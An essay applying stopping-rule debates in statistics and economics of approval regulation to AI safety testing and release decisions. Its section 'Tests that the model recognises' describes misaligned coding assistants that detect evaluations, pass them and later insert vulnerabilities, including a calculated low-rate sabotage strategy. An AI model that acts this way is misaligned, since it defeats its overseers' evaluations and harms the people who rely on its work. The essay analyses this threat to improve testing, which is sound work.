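The general claim behind this example is the likelihood principle. As Mayo (2025) states it in *Severe Testing*, once the data are in hand, all the evidence they give about a hypothesis within a statistical model lies in the likelihoods, meaning the probabilities of those data under the rival hypotheses. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage applied the principle to stopping in a 1963 paper for psychologists, which Rouder (2014) quotes: "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation." *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*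 (Fletcher, 2023) quotes a passage in which they allow a researcher to stop without a plan, whether because the researcher is tired, because the telephone rings, or, in a case close to motivated stopping, on "the casual impression that you have enough data to prove your point".

Savage had not always thought the stopping rule irrelevant. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, 1962), the record of a 1959 meeting, he recalls that the statistician George Barnard put the idea to him in 1952 and that he thought it a scandal. Barnard argued that a sequential design is a matter of what the experimenter intended, which nobody judging the experiment can see. Savage never liked that argument, but by 1959 he could scarcely believe that anyone resisted its conclusion. Barnard, meanwhile, had partly changed his mind. He still thought the stopping rule irrelevant to a choice between fully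 specified hypotheses, but he now thought it mattered when testing whether data fitted a single hypothesis with no alternatives yet worked out.

In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two assumptions that look harmless. Under the conditionality principle, if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the one that is run matters. Under the sufficiency principle, two outcomes carry the same evidence if they differ only in a detail whose probability, given everything else, does not depend on the hypothesis. If a coin toss chooses between A's plan and B's, and the test finds one harmful answer in 473, then which plan was chosen is such a detail, so the result is equally strong evidence under either plan. By the conditionality principle, the reader can then ignore the coin toss, so A's result on its own carries the same evidence as B's.

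Birnbaum later gave up the likelihood principle because it left no way to control the probability of misreading the data. His proof is also disputed; Mayo rejects it, and Gandenberger has published a new one. Fletcher considers conditionality the weak point. If a coin toss decides which of the two plans to follow, the experiment as a whole has an error rate halfway between theirs, so anyone who thinks that error rates affect evidence already has a reason to reject conditionality. This seems right, and it means that the theorem is unlikely to convert anybody, though it does show what a frequentist has to give up.

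### The severity objection

At the 1959 meeting, Peter Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule, but he considered this a flaw. "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that," he said of a man who deliberately stopped once his data had moved far enough from a hypothesis.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science, has built this complaint into a theory of evidence. She calls the methods she defends "error statistics" because using them to interpret data requires knowing how often the procedure goes wrong. Her severity requirement is that the data must agree with the claim, and that the test would probably have produced data that agreed less well with the claim if it were false. Both developers meet the first part. On the second, a model at the 1% limit would have failed A's test 95% of the time and B's 92.4% of the time. The gap is small because B extended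 its run only once. If B had been willing to keep extending its run indefinitely, applying an uncorrected 5% test at every look, such a model would have been certain to pass eventually, and the pass would be no evidence of safety.

Mayo (2013), in *Who is allowed to cheat?*, also answers the argument about hidden intentions. An experimenter's intentions determine the stopping rule, but the rule changes which results the procedure can produce. B's procedure turns some failures at request 299 into passes at request 473, whatever B's staff intended. Mayo's colleague I. J. Good, a Bayesian, liked to say that a frequentist can cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when ahead. Mayo replied that Bayesians may be the ones allowed to cheat, because they are free to ignore stopping early, whereas frequentists insist on correcting the error rate for it.

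Fletcher tries to restate the objection in terms that a Bayesian could accept. He imagines a researcher who catches flies one at a time to learn whether 50% or 60% of them have white eyes. The researcher stops as soon as the data favour 60% at all, or after seven flies. If the truth is 50%, the data will end up favouring 60% about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the researcher caught only one fly. Fletcher concludes that evidence should depend at least partly on the reliability of the procedure that produced it. The example is a fair criticism, but it counts even the slightest support for 60%, and a Bayesian would call most of those results almost worthless as evidence.

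Mayo (2025) also objects that a likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses and may leave out the one that matters, a problem that has nothing to do with stopping. After 100 harmless answers, a harm rate of 0.1% is 153 times better supported than a rate of 5%, but only about 2.5 times better supported than a rate of 1%. A developer that reported only the first figure would have shown very little about whether the harm rate is below the 1% limit.

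### The limit on foregone conclusions

Armitage suspected that a patient experimenter could lead a Bayesian to any conclusion. Savage replied that this was as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine. He described an urn with either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone who wants to "prove" that the urn is mostly red keeps drawing, putting each ball back, until the likelihood ratio in favour of mostly red exceeds 10. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black one divides it by 3, so the experimenter must draw three more reds than blacks. If the urn is in fact mostly black, the chance of never reaching that ratio is 26/27.

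The same reasoning limits a developer's ability to sway a Bayesian reader by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 0.6 that the model is safe, and the developer plans to test until that probability reaches 0.95.

1. Whenever testing stops at the target, the reader's probability that the model is safe is at least 0.95. Averaged over every way of getting there, P(safe and target reached) ≥ 0.95 × P(target reached).
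2. The left-hand side cannot exceed the prior probability that the model is safe, which is 0.6. So P(target reached) ≤ 0.6 / 0.95, or about 0.63.
3. When the target is reached, the probability that the model is unsafe is at most 0.05. So P(unsafe and target reached) ≤ 0.05 × 0.63, or about 0.032.
4. The prior probability of an unsafe model is 0.4. Dividing by it gives P(target reached | unsafe) ≤ 0.079.

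So the developer has at most a 63% chance of raising the reader's probability that the model is safe from 0.6 to 0.95, and at most an 8% chance if the model is unsafe. The 8% is again Ville's bound, because the increase requires a likelihood ratio of 12.7, and 1/12.7 is 0.079. If the only possible harm rates are 0.1% and 1%, the fastest way to reach 0.95 is 281 harmless answers in a row, which a model with a 1% harm rate gives 5.9% of the time.

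Even Bayesians who ignore the stopping rule do not treat every 5% pass as equally strong evidence. In the earlier three-look plan, the likelihood ratio for 0.1% against 1% is 15 after no failures in 299 requests, 7.2 after one in 473 and 2.9 after two in 628. A developer that has to extend its run to pass therefore has weaker evidence, and the reader's posterior falls from 96% to 91% to 81% without any correction for the extra looks.

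This argument depends on several assumptions. The statistical model must be right, and the prior must not depend on the stopping rule. Some Bayesians use priors that do. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) notes that the rule can affect "objective" priors, which come from a formula rather than anyone's beliefs. Probabilities must also be countably additive, meaning that the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Step 1 needs this because testing could stop after any number of answers. Fletcher reports that Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1996 that a countably additive prior rules out foregone conclusions, while some priors that are only finitely additive allow them. Usually, the prior that allows them is one spread evenly over an infinite range. With such a prior for an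 average, an experimenter who samples until the Bayesian's 95% interval excludes zero is certain to succeed, even if the true average is zero. Harm rates lie between 0 and 1, so an ordinary prior for them avoids this problem.

For safety testing, a more important limitation is that the 8% is an average over the unsafe models the reader thinks possible, weighted by the prior, and need not hold for each of them. If the reader divides the 0.4 equally between harm rates of 1% and 5%, a 5% model will almost never bring the reader to 0.95, but a 1% model will do so about 16% of the time. Savage admitted at the meeting that a determined experimenter is almost sure to fool someone if the truth lies barely on the wrong side of the line, but he argued that the person fooled had thought such a truth very improbable. That defence may not reassure a regulator who worries mainly about models just over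 the limit. The e-value test described earlier, which compares 0.1% with the limit itself, has a guarantee that holds for every unsafe rate.

### Where a Bayesian should attend to the rule

Bayesians and frequentists agree that stopping rules matter before the data arrive. Steele (2013), in *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference*, argues that a Bayesian choosing a test has to consider all its possible outcomes, but that only a frequentist still needs the unrealised ones afterwards. She suggests that people who distrust optional stopping may be reacting to what the choice of rule can reveal about the experimenter's beliefs or wishes when the experimenter and the reader are different people. Fletcher objects that honest researchers also stop on good results, and their honesty doesn't make their methods more reliable. It is also unclear whether what the choice reveals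 should make readers trust the result less or more. Deborah Mayo and Michael Kruse remarked in 2001 that an experimenter determined to refute a hypothesis may know that it is false. Similarly, a developer might push for a pass because it has private grounds for confidence.

In a comment on Mayo's 2013 post, Gelman (2014) explained that the likelihood principle holds for Bayesian inference within a model, provided that stopping depends only on the observed data, but not for checking whether the model fits. He added that letting the data determine when to stop makes even the inference more sensitive to wrong assumptions.

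Gandenberger's answer concerns incentives. He agrees that Mammona's data and Charis's should lead to the same beliefs, but a regulator also has to think about the next trial. If it ignores stopping rules, researchers will learn to use the ones that suit them. The regulator may therefore demand a higher likelihood ratio from those who test until they hit a target, or refuse such tests altogether, if it announces the policy beforehand and sticks to it. It should do so when

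Δ₀ × *P* × *W* > Δₐ.

Δ₀ is the rise in the chance of approving a bad product when the researcher switches from a fixed sample to sampling until the result reaches the target, and Δₐ is the rise in the chance of approving a good one. *P* is the regulator's odds that the product is bad. *W* is how much is at stake in rejecting a bad product, relative to approving a good one.

Suppose a regulator approves a model when the likelihood ratio for a harmful-answer rate of 0.1% against 1% is at least 19. By Gandenberger's reasoning, this cut-off is right only if *P* × *W* is about 19. With a fixed sample of 628 requests, a model passes if it gives at most one harmful answer, which happens 1.3% of the time for a 1% model and 87% of the time for a 0.1% model. If the developer may instead stop whenever the ratio reaches 19, up to a limit of 837 requests, these figures rise to 5.0% and 96%. Good approvals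 rise by about 9 percentage points, but bad ones rise by 3.7 points and each counts 19 times as much, so the regulator should penalise target-chasing. It would still draw the same conclusion from the same answers under either plan.

Gandenberger accepts an awkward limit to the argument. If an apocalypse leaves one sick survivor with a supply of the drug and Mammona's report, the survivor has no future researchers to discipline and should ignore how Mammona decided when to stop. Mayo would presumably disagree. Safety evaluations differ because the same few developers come back with new models.

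### When the reader has only a summary

All the Bayesian arguments for ignoring the stopping rule assume that the reader has the data. An outsider who reads a release announcement often has much less. A count and a total, such as "one harmful answer in 473", are enough if they cover everything the developer ran, but the word "passed" alone is not enough. A 0.1% model passes A's test 92% of the time and a 1% model 5.0% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for "passed" is about 18. Under B's plan the figures are 93% and 7.6%, and the ratio is about 12. The stopping rule no longer cancels, because the reader has to consider all the runs of answers that would have led to a pass.

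The difference becomes large when the developer may have left something out. Suppose the developer reports 299 harmless answers in a row, and the reader again starts with a probability of 0.6 that the harm rate is 0.1% and 0.4 that it is 1%.

| What the developer did | Chance of this announcement at 0.1% | Chance at 1% | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made one run and would have reported any result | 74% | 5.0% | 15 | 96% |
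| Made up to 3 runs and reported only a clean one | 98% | 14% | 7.0 | 91% |
| Made up to 14 runs and reported only a clean one | almost 100% | 51% | 2.0 | 75% |
| Repeated runs without limit until one was clean | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 60% |

These are ordinary applications of Bayes' theorem, with no frequentist correction. In the last row the announcement was certain, so it should not change the reader's estimate. A reader who doesn't know which row applies has to average over them. If the first and third are equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 3.1 and the posterior is 82%. This is much closer to the bad case than to the good one, because most of the clean announcements about unsafe models come from developers that discard runs.

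Learning the stopping rule can also change what a reader thinks about missing data. Gandenberger imagines a drug regulator who suspects that Mammona ran an unreported pilot study. The regulator reasons that Mammona would be unlikely to have risked a one-sided stopping rule unless the pilot had gone badly. The rule is then informative for the regulator but not for Mammona, who knows what the pilot found. An AI developer's outside readers are in the regulator's position whenever earlier versions, trial batches or abandoned test sets might exist. If the developer publishes a log of every run, a Bayesian can again ignore the reason for stopping, but Mayo would still ask how easily an unsafe model could have produced the same log.

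## When another test is worth its cost, and to whom

A reader with a complete log of a developer's tests can work out the probability that the model is unsafe. Whether the developer should have run another test is a separate question, which depends on what the result could have changed, what the test would have cost, and who would have suffered if the model was unsafe.

### Free evidence

The value of information is how much seeing more evidence first is expected to improve a decision. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that this value is never negative for an ideal agent, so looking at free evidence before deciding cannot lower expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why it is better to act on a probability correctly calculated from a lot of evidence than on one correctly calculated from a little. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of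 Evidence* (2024) presents Good's proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and work by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931.

Suppose the agent has several possible acts and can run a test with several possible results. Write P(*H*ᵢ) for the probability of hypothesis *i*, *E*ₖ for the test's *k*-th possible result, and *u*ᵢⱼ for the utility of act *j* if hypothesis *i* is true. Good's theorem is the inequality

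Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) P(*E*ₖ | *H*ᵢ) *u*ᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) P(*E*ₖ | *H*ᵢ) *u*ᵢⱼ.

The left side is the value of running the test and picking the best act for each result, and the right side is the value of picking a single act without testing. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has run the test can still choose that same act whatever the result. It is larger unless one act is best after every possible result, so a free test is worthless only if no result would change the decision. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's suspicion of people who stop searching while plenty of evidence is still easy to get.

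The theorem needs more assumptions than it seems to. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, point out that a "free" observation must take no time or money and involve no missed opportunities, and that making it must not affect any event on which the outcome depends. In one of their counterexamples, an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, and an observer can read it only to within one step either way. A bet on "odd" and a bet on "even" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar. Without looking, the observer has no reason to buy either. If the hand is at 53, the observer can tell from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the observer buys the losing bet, and the same thing happens at every position. The example depends on a disputed account of perception, according to which the observer cannot tell exactly which positions the glance has ruled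 out.

A more practical worry is that a developer may have no exact probability to start from. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a team that can only put the chance that a system is unsafe somewhere between 2% and 10%. According to Gregory Wheeler, Bayesians reply that purported exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning, which the agent should weigh against the quality of the choice. For a developer, one such cost is that other people may see the result.

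### A release decision worked through

Suppose releasing an unsafe model costs 100 units and withholding a safe one costs 10. Releasing a safe model or withholding an unsafe one costs nothing. One more test costs 1, including the delay. It catches half of all unsafe models and never fails a safe one. Each new test differs enough from the earlier ones to catch half of the unsafe models that passed them.

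Let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe. Releasing it now has an expected cost of 100*p*. Testing once, and releasing only after a clean result, has an expected cost of 1 + 50*p*. Testing is the cheaper of the two when

1 + 50*p* < 100*p*, that is, when *p* > 2%.

A developer that would otherwise release a model should test it first if the probability *p* that the model is unsafe exceeds *c*/(*dL*), where *c* is the cost of the test, *d* is the fraction of unsafe models it catches, and *L* is the loss from releasing an unsafe model.

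A developer that starts at 5% should therefore run a test. If the result is clean, *p* falls to 2.6%, which is still high enough to justify another test. A second clean result lowers it to 1.3%, and the developer should then stop testing and release the model. If the model fails either test, the developer should withhold it.

| Clean tests required before release | Probability "unsafe" at release | Expected cost if the developer bears all the harm | Expected cost if it bears a fifth of the harm |
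|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.6% | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 3.23 | 2.23 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.56 | 3.06 |

Here the developer is right to stop after two clean tests, even though this means stopping on favourable results, because a third test would cost more than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Testing is also not worthwhile if *p* is above about 53%. The developer should then withhold the model at once, because even the best testing plan would cost more than giving up a model that is probably unsafe.

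Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but the developer bears only a fifth of the harm from an unsafe release, and users and bystanders bear the rest. The developer's own loss is then 20, so it should test only if *p* is above 1/(0.5 × 20), or 10%. At 5% it releases the model immediately. This saves it 1.23 compared with the two-test plan, but raises the total expected cost to everyone from 3.23 to 5.

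The two developers hold the same beliefs and differ only in their losses. The one that stops at once is not deceiving itself, and it would withhold the model if it ran a test and the model failed. So this is not motivated stopping in Yudkowsky's sense, though the public is no better off. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell why the developer stopped, because the cut-off depends only on the ratio of *c* to *L*. A developer that bears all the harm but loses 5 with every test, perhaps because a rival is about to launch, also stops at 10%.

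A developer's losses also determine which warnings it can ignore. Suppose the probability *p* that a model is unsafe is 5%, and a free test fails half of unsafe models but also 40% of safe ones. A failure raises *p* only to 6.2%. Releasing the model has a lower expected loss than withholding it until *p* reaches 1/11, about 9.1%, so the developer would release it whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing to the developer. For a developer that bears only a fifth of the harm, the break-even point rises to one in three.

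### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science discuss the same dependence on losses under the name "inductive risk", the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, wrote that how sure we need to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". His examples came from industrial quality control, but he thought the point was general. He wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. *Inductive Risk* quotes Heather Douglas, who wrote in 2009 that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

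In the worked case, the burden of proof is the 2% cut-off. If the loss from releasing an unsafe model were 1,000 instead of 100, the cut-off would be 0.2%, and the developer would need five clean tests instead of two. Rudner's argument also bears on whose losses count, because he meant the importance of a mistake "in the typically ethical sense". A developer that counts only its own fifth of the harm follows the form of his rule but ignores most of the harm that makes the mistake ethically important.

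Richard Jeffrey (1956) disputed Rudner's premise that scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses. On a view like this, a safety team that has finished testing could report that *p* is 5% and leave the release decision to somebody else. But somebody still had to decide that 5% was good enough to report and that another test was not worth running, and that decision depends on the losses as much as the release decision does.

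### Influence without hiding anything

So far the developer has decided alone. When a regulator or customer decides on the basis of the developer's tests, more evidence can hurt the developer, so it may prefer to stop even when testing is free. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005), a working paper with a later version published in 2007, analyses this case. A "leader" can generate free evidence one signal at a time, and everyone sees each signal as it arrives. A "decision-maker" then chooses an act. The leader wants a particular act whatever the truth is, while the decision-maker wants the act that fits the truth. The leader knows no more than anyone else and cannot lie or hide evidence, so it controls only when the evidence stops. One of the paper's examples is a committee chair who can keep a discussion going or call the vote.

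If the leader cares mostly about getting its favourite act, its best strategy is to stop as soon as the decision-maker is just willing to choose that act, and otherwise to continue until the truth is almost certain. In Brocas and Carrillo's example, the decision-maker starts with a probability of ½ that the leader's favourite act is right and chooses it only if that probability reaches ⅔. When the act is wrong, she still chooses it half the time.

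The same can happen with a regulator that has the losses above and starts with a probability of 0.6 that a model is safe. It will approve the model once the probability that it is unsafe falls to 1/11. If the developer can run free tests that each shift this probability only slightly, and stops at exactly that point, the regulator approves the model with probability 0.6/(10/11), or 66%. It always approves a safe model, and it approves an unsafe one 15% of the time. The 66% is the highest rate possible with a Bayesian regulator under the earlier limit on foregone conclusions.

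The regulator gains nothing from this testing. Without tests, it would have withheld the model, at an expected loss of 10 × 0.6 = 6. With the developer's tests, it approves the model 66% of the time and faces an expected loss of 100/11 on each approval, so its overall expected loss is still 0.66 × 100/11 = 6. If the regulator had controlled the free tests itself, it could have reduced its expected loss to nearly zero.

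The regulator can protect itself with its own source of evidence, but not by drawing inferences from the developer's decision to stop. In models where one side has private information, silence suggests bad news. Here the developer has no private information, so stopping reveals only that it was satisfied with the evidence so far or feared what might come next. Brocas and Carrillo show that if the decision-maker can pay to learn the truth, the party producing the evidence has to provide more of it, until the decision-maker no longer wants to pay. If the regulator could settle the question for a cost of 1, it would investigate unless the probability of "unsafe" was 1% or less, so the developer would have to keep testing until the probability fell that low. Unsafe models would then get approval only 1.5% of the time, and the regulator's expected cost would fall to about 0.6, even though it never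 investigated.

These results rest on strong assumptions, and the hardest to apply to AI is that everyone sees every result. Brocas and Carrillo find that the leader does no better by gathering evidence privately and then choosing what to show, provided the decision-maker can verify what she sees and treats anything missing as bad news. She can only treat missing evidence as bad news if she knows it is missing, and the reader of a release report often cannot tell.

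### Who should control testing and approval

Free tests make the regulator's case for controlling them look very strong. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, add a cost of research, which the "informer" pays, and a preference on both sides for payoffs that come sooner. The informer, such as a drug company, gains a fixed amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The "evaluator" gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. As in Wald's test, research continues between two limits, one at which the evidence is good enough for approval and one at which the informer gives up. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements:

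- **Informer authority:** the informer decides when to stop and makes a single request, which the evaluator must accept or refuse.
- **No commitment:** the evaluator can respond to a request by waiting for more research.
- **Evaluator commitment:** the evaluator announces a standard before the research begins and keeps to it.

They link these to the history of American drug regulation. Early in the twentieth century, companies decided when to market a drug, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. In 1938, after the toxic medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data before marketing, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gradually gained the power to ask for more. The 1962 amendments, which followed the thalidomide disaster, moved the FDA towards setting its standards in advance.

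Informer authority results in the most bad products being approved, because the informer stops testing as soon as the evaluator is just willing to approve. It also results in the fewest good products being lost, because an informer facing a low standard has more reason to continue after bad results. Both sides do at least as well when the evaluator commits in advance as when it doesn't. Without a commitment, an evaluator that doesn't pay for research wants somewhat more of it, and an informer that expects this gives up sooner.

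Suppose, using the tests from the worked case, that a model is unsafe with probability 0.4, each test costs the developer 2, and approval is worth 10 to the developer. The regulator is willing to approve the model after three clean tests, which lower *p* to 7.7%. The developer would run 2.5 tests on average, since a failure ends the process, and would get approval 65% of the time. It would expect to gain 6.5 and spend 5, so it takes part. If four tests were required, it would expect to gain 6.25 and spend 6.3, so it would not start. But after three clean results, the regulator would want a fourth. Unless the regulator can commit to stopping at three, the developer will not start testing, and the regulator will have to withhold the model, with an expected loss of 6 instead of 5.

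Evaluator commitment solves this problem but may still lead to too much research. Suppose approval is worth 40 to the developer and each test costs 6. The developer will accept a standard of at most five tests, and the regulator, which pays for none of them, will set that standard. The developer would stop after three tests under informer authority. The two extra tests reduce the expected harm from 5 to 1.25, but they cut the developer's expected profit from 11 to 1.85, so three tests are better for the two sides combined. If tests were free, the stricter standard would reduce the developer's expected profit by only 1.5, through lost approvals, and five tests would be better than three.

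Henry and Ottaviani prove more generally that informer authority gives the highest total welfare when research is costly enough, and that evaluator commitment is better when research is free and nobody minds delay.

This does not support letting AI developers certify themselves. Under informer authority the evaluator keeps a veto, and a developer that needs nobody's approval faces no such check. Total welfare also gives the developer's profit, even from unsafe products, the same weight as harm to others. In the example with free tests, the 1.5 that the developer loses is entirely profit on unsafe models. In the main model, there is no liability, approval is irreversible and the evaluator bears the harm. A company choosing an AI system for its own staff would bear only part of the harm if the system could also help strangers commit crimes, so it would set its standard too low.

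Sending another thousand requests to a model also costs much less than recruiting patients for a clinical trial, which favours giving the evaluator control. The case is weaker when a test needs months of expert work or when delay itself does serious harm.

### Standards that change during testing

Henry and Ottaviani's evaluator commits to one approval standard whatever the results. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, lets the standard depend on all the results so far. When the regulator and developer start with the same information, the regulator's best rule begins with a fixed standard. If the results become so bad that the developer is about to quit, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the developer testing, and lowers it again each time the evidence reaches a new low. The regulator never raises the standard afterwards, and ends the process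 if the evidence falls to a fixed floor.

This seems to reward motivated continuation, since the developer with the worst results gets the easiest test. The regulator accepts this because the developer pays for most or all of the research, and later results may show that the product is good. As Henry and Ottaviani describe the rule, the standard never falls below the level at which approval is worthwhile in expectation. But the error rate is no longer constant, because in McClellan's model products that took a long time to win approval are more likely to be bad than those that won it quickly. A regulator that has promised a 5% limit on false reassurance, however long testing lasts, could not adopt the rule unchanged.

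McClellan sees similar reasoning in the FDA's 2018 proposal to relax its criteria for Alzheimer's drugs after many failed trials, although those failures involved different companies' drugs. He also considers a developer with private information about its product. The regulator may then offer a fast track with a lower standard at first, but if the results turn bad, the standard jumps to a higher level than before as a penalty. A developer that privately doubts its product expects to lose the fast track, so it has less reason to ask for it. Costly testing can even help the regulator by discouraging developers from exaggerating their confidence.

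The model assumes that the regulator keeps its promises, sees every result and cannot pay the developer to continue. McClellan suggests that compulsory registration of experiments would make the results visible. The model also assumes that a developer who quits the test abandons the product. This is more doubtful for AI, because a developer with bad results can retrain its AI model and apply again, or release it anyway if it needs no approval. If retraining is the likely response, the regulator has less reason to lower the standard.

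### Deterring developers that expect to fail

A stopping rule also affects which developers submit a model. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, study a company that knows how good its product is and decides whether to run a trial. The company chooses the sample size beforehand, so it can't use interim results to decide when to stop. The regulator announces a significance level and approves any product whose *p*-value falls below it. A company with an ineffective product still has a small chance of passing by luck, and it runs the trial if that chance multiplied by the revenue from approval exceeds the trial's cost.

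Below some critical significance level, therefore, no ineffective product is worth submitting. A stricter test than that would prevent no more bad approvals and would keep out some good products, so the regulator's best level is never below the critical one. The best level may be higher if the regulator cares a lot about losing good products.

A product exactly as good as the existing ones passes a 5% test about 5% of the time, so the critical level is roughly the cost of a trial divided by the revenue from approval. For heart drugs, Hossain and colleagues use a median fixed cost of $141 million and a median revenue of $3.56 billion, which gives about 4% before adding the cost per patient. They conclude that the usual 5% level suits the median drug. This agreement is some evidence for the 5% level, but not strong evidence, because their revenue figures for heart drugs range from $1 billion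 to $10 billion, which moves the critical level from about 14% down to 1.4%.

For AI the ratio could be far smaller. Suppose an evaluation costs $1 million and a release is worth $1 billion. The critical level is then 0.1%. With a 5% test, a developer that knew its model was exactly at the harm limit would still expect to gain $50 million from a $1 million attempt. A significance level that deters companies from testing hopeless drugs might not deter developers from testing unsafe models, and a second attempt after a failure would be just as attractive. The comparison assumes that the developer has no other costs to recover before release and already knows how safe its model is, though in practice it may be testing partly to find out.

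Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply this approach to companies that sell access to AI models. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn depending on the test results. The aim is that no non-compliant provider can expect to recover its fee, while every compliant one can expect a profit. Such a licence is the fee multiplied by an e-value, as defined earlier, because a non-compliant provider's average payout is at most the fee.

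Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable set of licences exists only if mixing non-compliant models can never produce a compliant one, and if models exactly at the limit count as non-compliant. The 1% limit on harmful answers meets both conditions, because no mixture of models with harm rates of 1% or more can have a rate below 1%. A checklist with a separate limit for each type of request may fail the first condition. Suppose the limits are 1% for chemistry requests and 1% for hacking requests, and a provider has two models. One gives harmful answers to 1.5% of chemistry requests and no hacking requests, and the other does the reverse. Each model fails the checklist, but a service that picks between them with equal probability has a rate of 0.75% in both categories and passes. A regulator that wants to refuse such mixtures will also have to turn away some providers that comply.

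### Withdrawal and liability after release

Most of these models treat release as final. *Regulation with experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) lets learning continue after release, so a company or regulator can withdraw a product once there is enough evidence against it. This lowers the value of testing beforehand. If prompt withdrawal reduced the loss caused by releasing an unsafe model from 100 to 30 in the worked case, the cut-off for another test would rise from 2% to 6.7%, and even a developer that bears all the harm should release at 5% without testing further.

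Liability gives a developer more reason to test. If the developer that bore a fifth of the harm had to compensate everyone else, its loss would return to 100 and it would run the two tests. Henry and colleagues find that liability is useful where an activity brings small benefits to others, but should give way where those benefits are large, because it would discourage too much of the activity. A developer that receives only part of a model's social benefit but pays for all its harm would hold back too many good models. Henry and colleagues also conclude that when regulators require authorisation before release, the standard should be lenient.

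The argument for leniency depends on how much harm withdrawal can undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse activities that are hard to reverse and whose effects become clear only once they are under way, and ask when a regulator should commit not to review them again. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Some harms may also be complete before anyone notices them. In such cases the loss from an unsafe release stays close to 100, and the argument for leniency is much weaker.

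### Tests that the model recognises

Every calculation so far has assumed that an unsafe model is as likely to misbehave in a test as in use. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) show why this assumption matters. They imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a company that will deploy it if it produces secure code in all of 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant inserted a vulnerability in 1% of tasks, both in tests and in real work, a clean record would reduce the odds that the assistant was misaligned from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could tell tests from real work, it could write secure code in every test and insert vulnerabilities later. Aligned and misaligned assistants would then both be certain to pass, so the odds would stay even however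 many tests the company ran. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

In the worked case, a test that every unsafe model recognises has *d* = 0, so no probability of "unsafe" is high enough to justify its cost. Suppose instead that one in five unsafe models recognises every test of this kind and passes, while each test catches half of the others. After two clean tests, the probability of "unsafe" has fallen from 5% to 2.1%, still above the original 2% cut-off. But half of the remaining unsafe models recognise the tests, so another test would catch only a quarter of them. It would cost 1 and prevent an expected loss of about 0.5, so the developer should stop running these tests, though a different kind of test might still be worth running.

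Disguising the tests helps, but a strategic model may still be harder to catch than a careless one. Suppose the coding assistant cannot tell tests from real work and faces 1,000 tests followed by 10,000 real tasks. If it is misaligned and maximises the expected number of vulnerabilities it inserts in real work, it will have about a 0.1% chance of inserting one in each task. It then passes all the tests 37% of the time. A clean record therefore lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned only from 50% to 27%, and if it is misaligned, the company can expect about ten vulnerabilities in the real work.

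## Philosophical accounts of closing an inquiry on a welcome answer

A developer can stop testing at the right moment for a bad reason. In the worked release decision, two clean tests justified release, and would have done so even if the team had badly wanted a pass. Philosophers have asked what, if anything, is wrong with a belief that fits the evidence when the believer wanted a particular answer while gathering it. They call the decision to stop "closing" the inquiry. According to *Justified Closure of Inquiry*, a person who does this stops looking for evidence and does not expect to start again, although they may.

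### Only the evidence in hand

Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence, however the believer got that evidence. Flores and Woodard (2023), in *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, argue that this view is incomplete and quote several philosophers who limit rationality in this way. Richard Feldman holds that decisions about further searching raise "moral or prudential questions rather than epistemic questions" (epistemic questions concern knowledge and justified belief). Stewart Cohen thinks that anyone who says rationality requires further searching has confused rationality with curiosity.

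Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, imagines someone who always believes exactly what the evidence supports but chooses which questions to pursue according to which answers would be good to believe. This person investigates a topic further when the evidence is unwelcome, hoping it will improve, and leaves the topic alone when the evidence is welcome. Over time their beliefs should drift towards the comfortable ones, though each belief always fits the evidence they have. Kelly considers such a person perfectly rational in the epistemic sense. He also distinguishes the motive for an investigation from the way it is conducted, since someone who hopes for one answer can still be open to the other.

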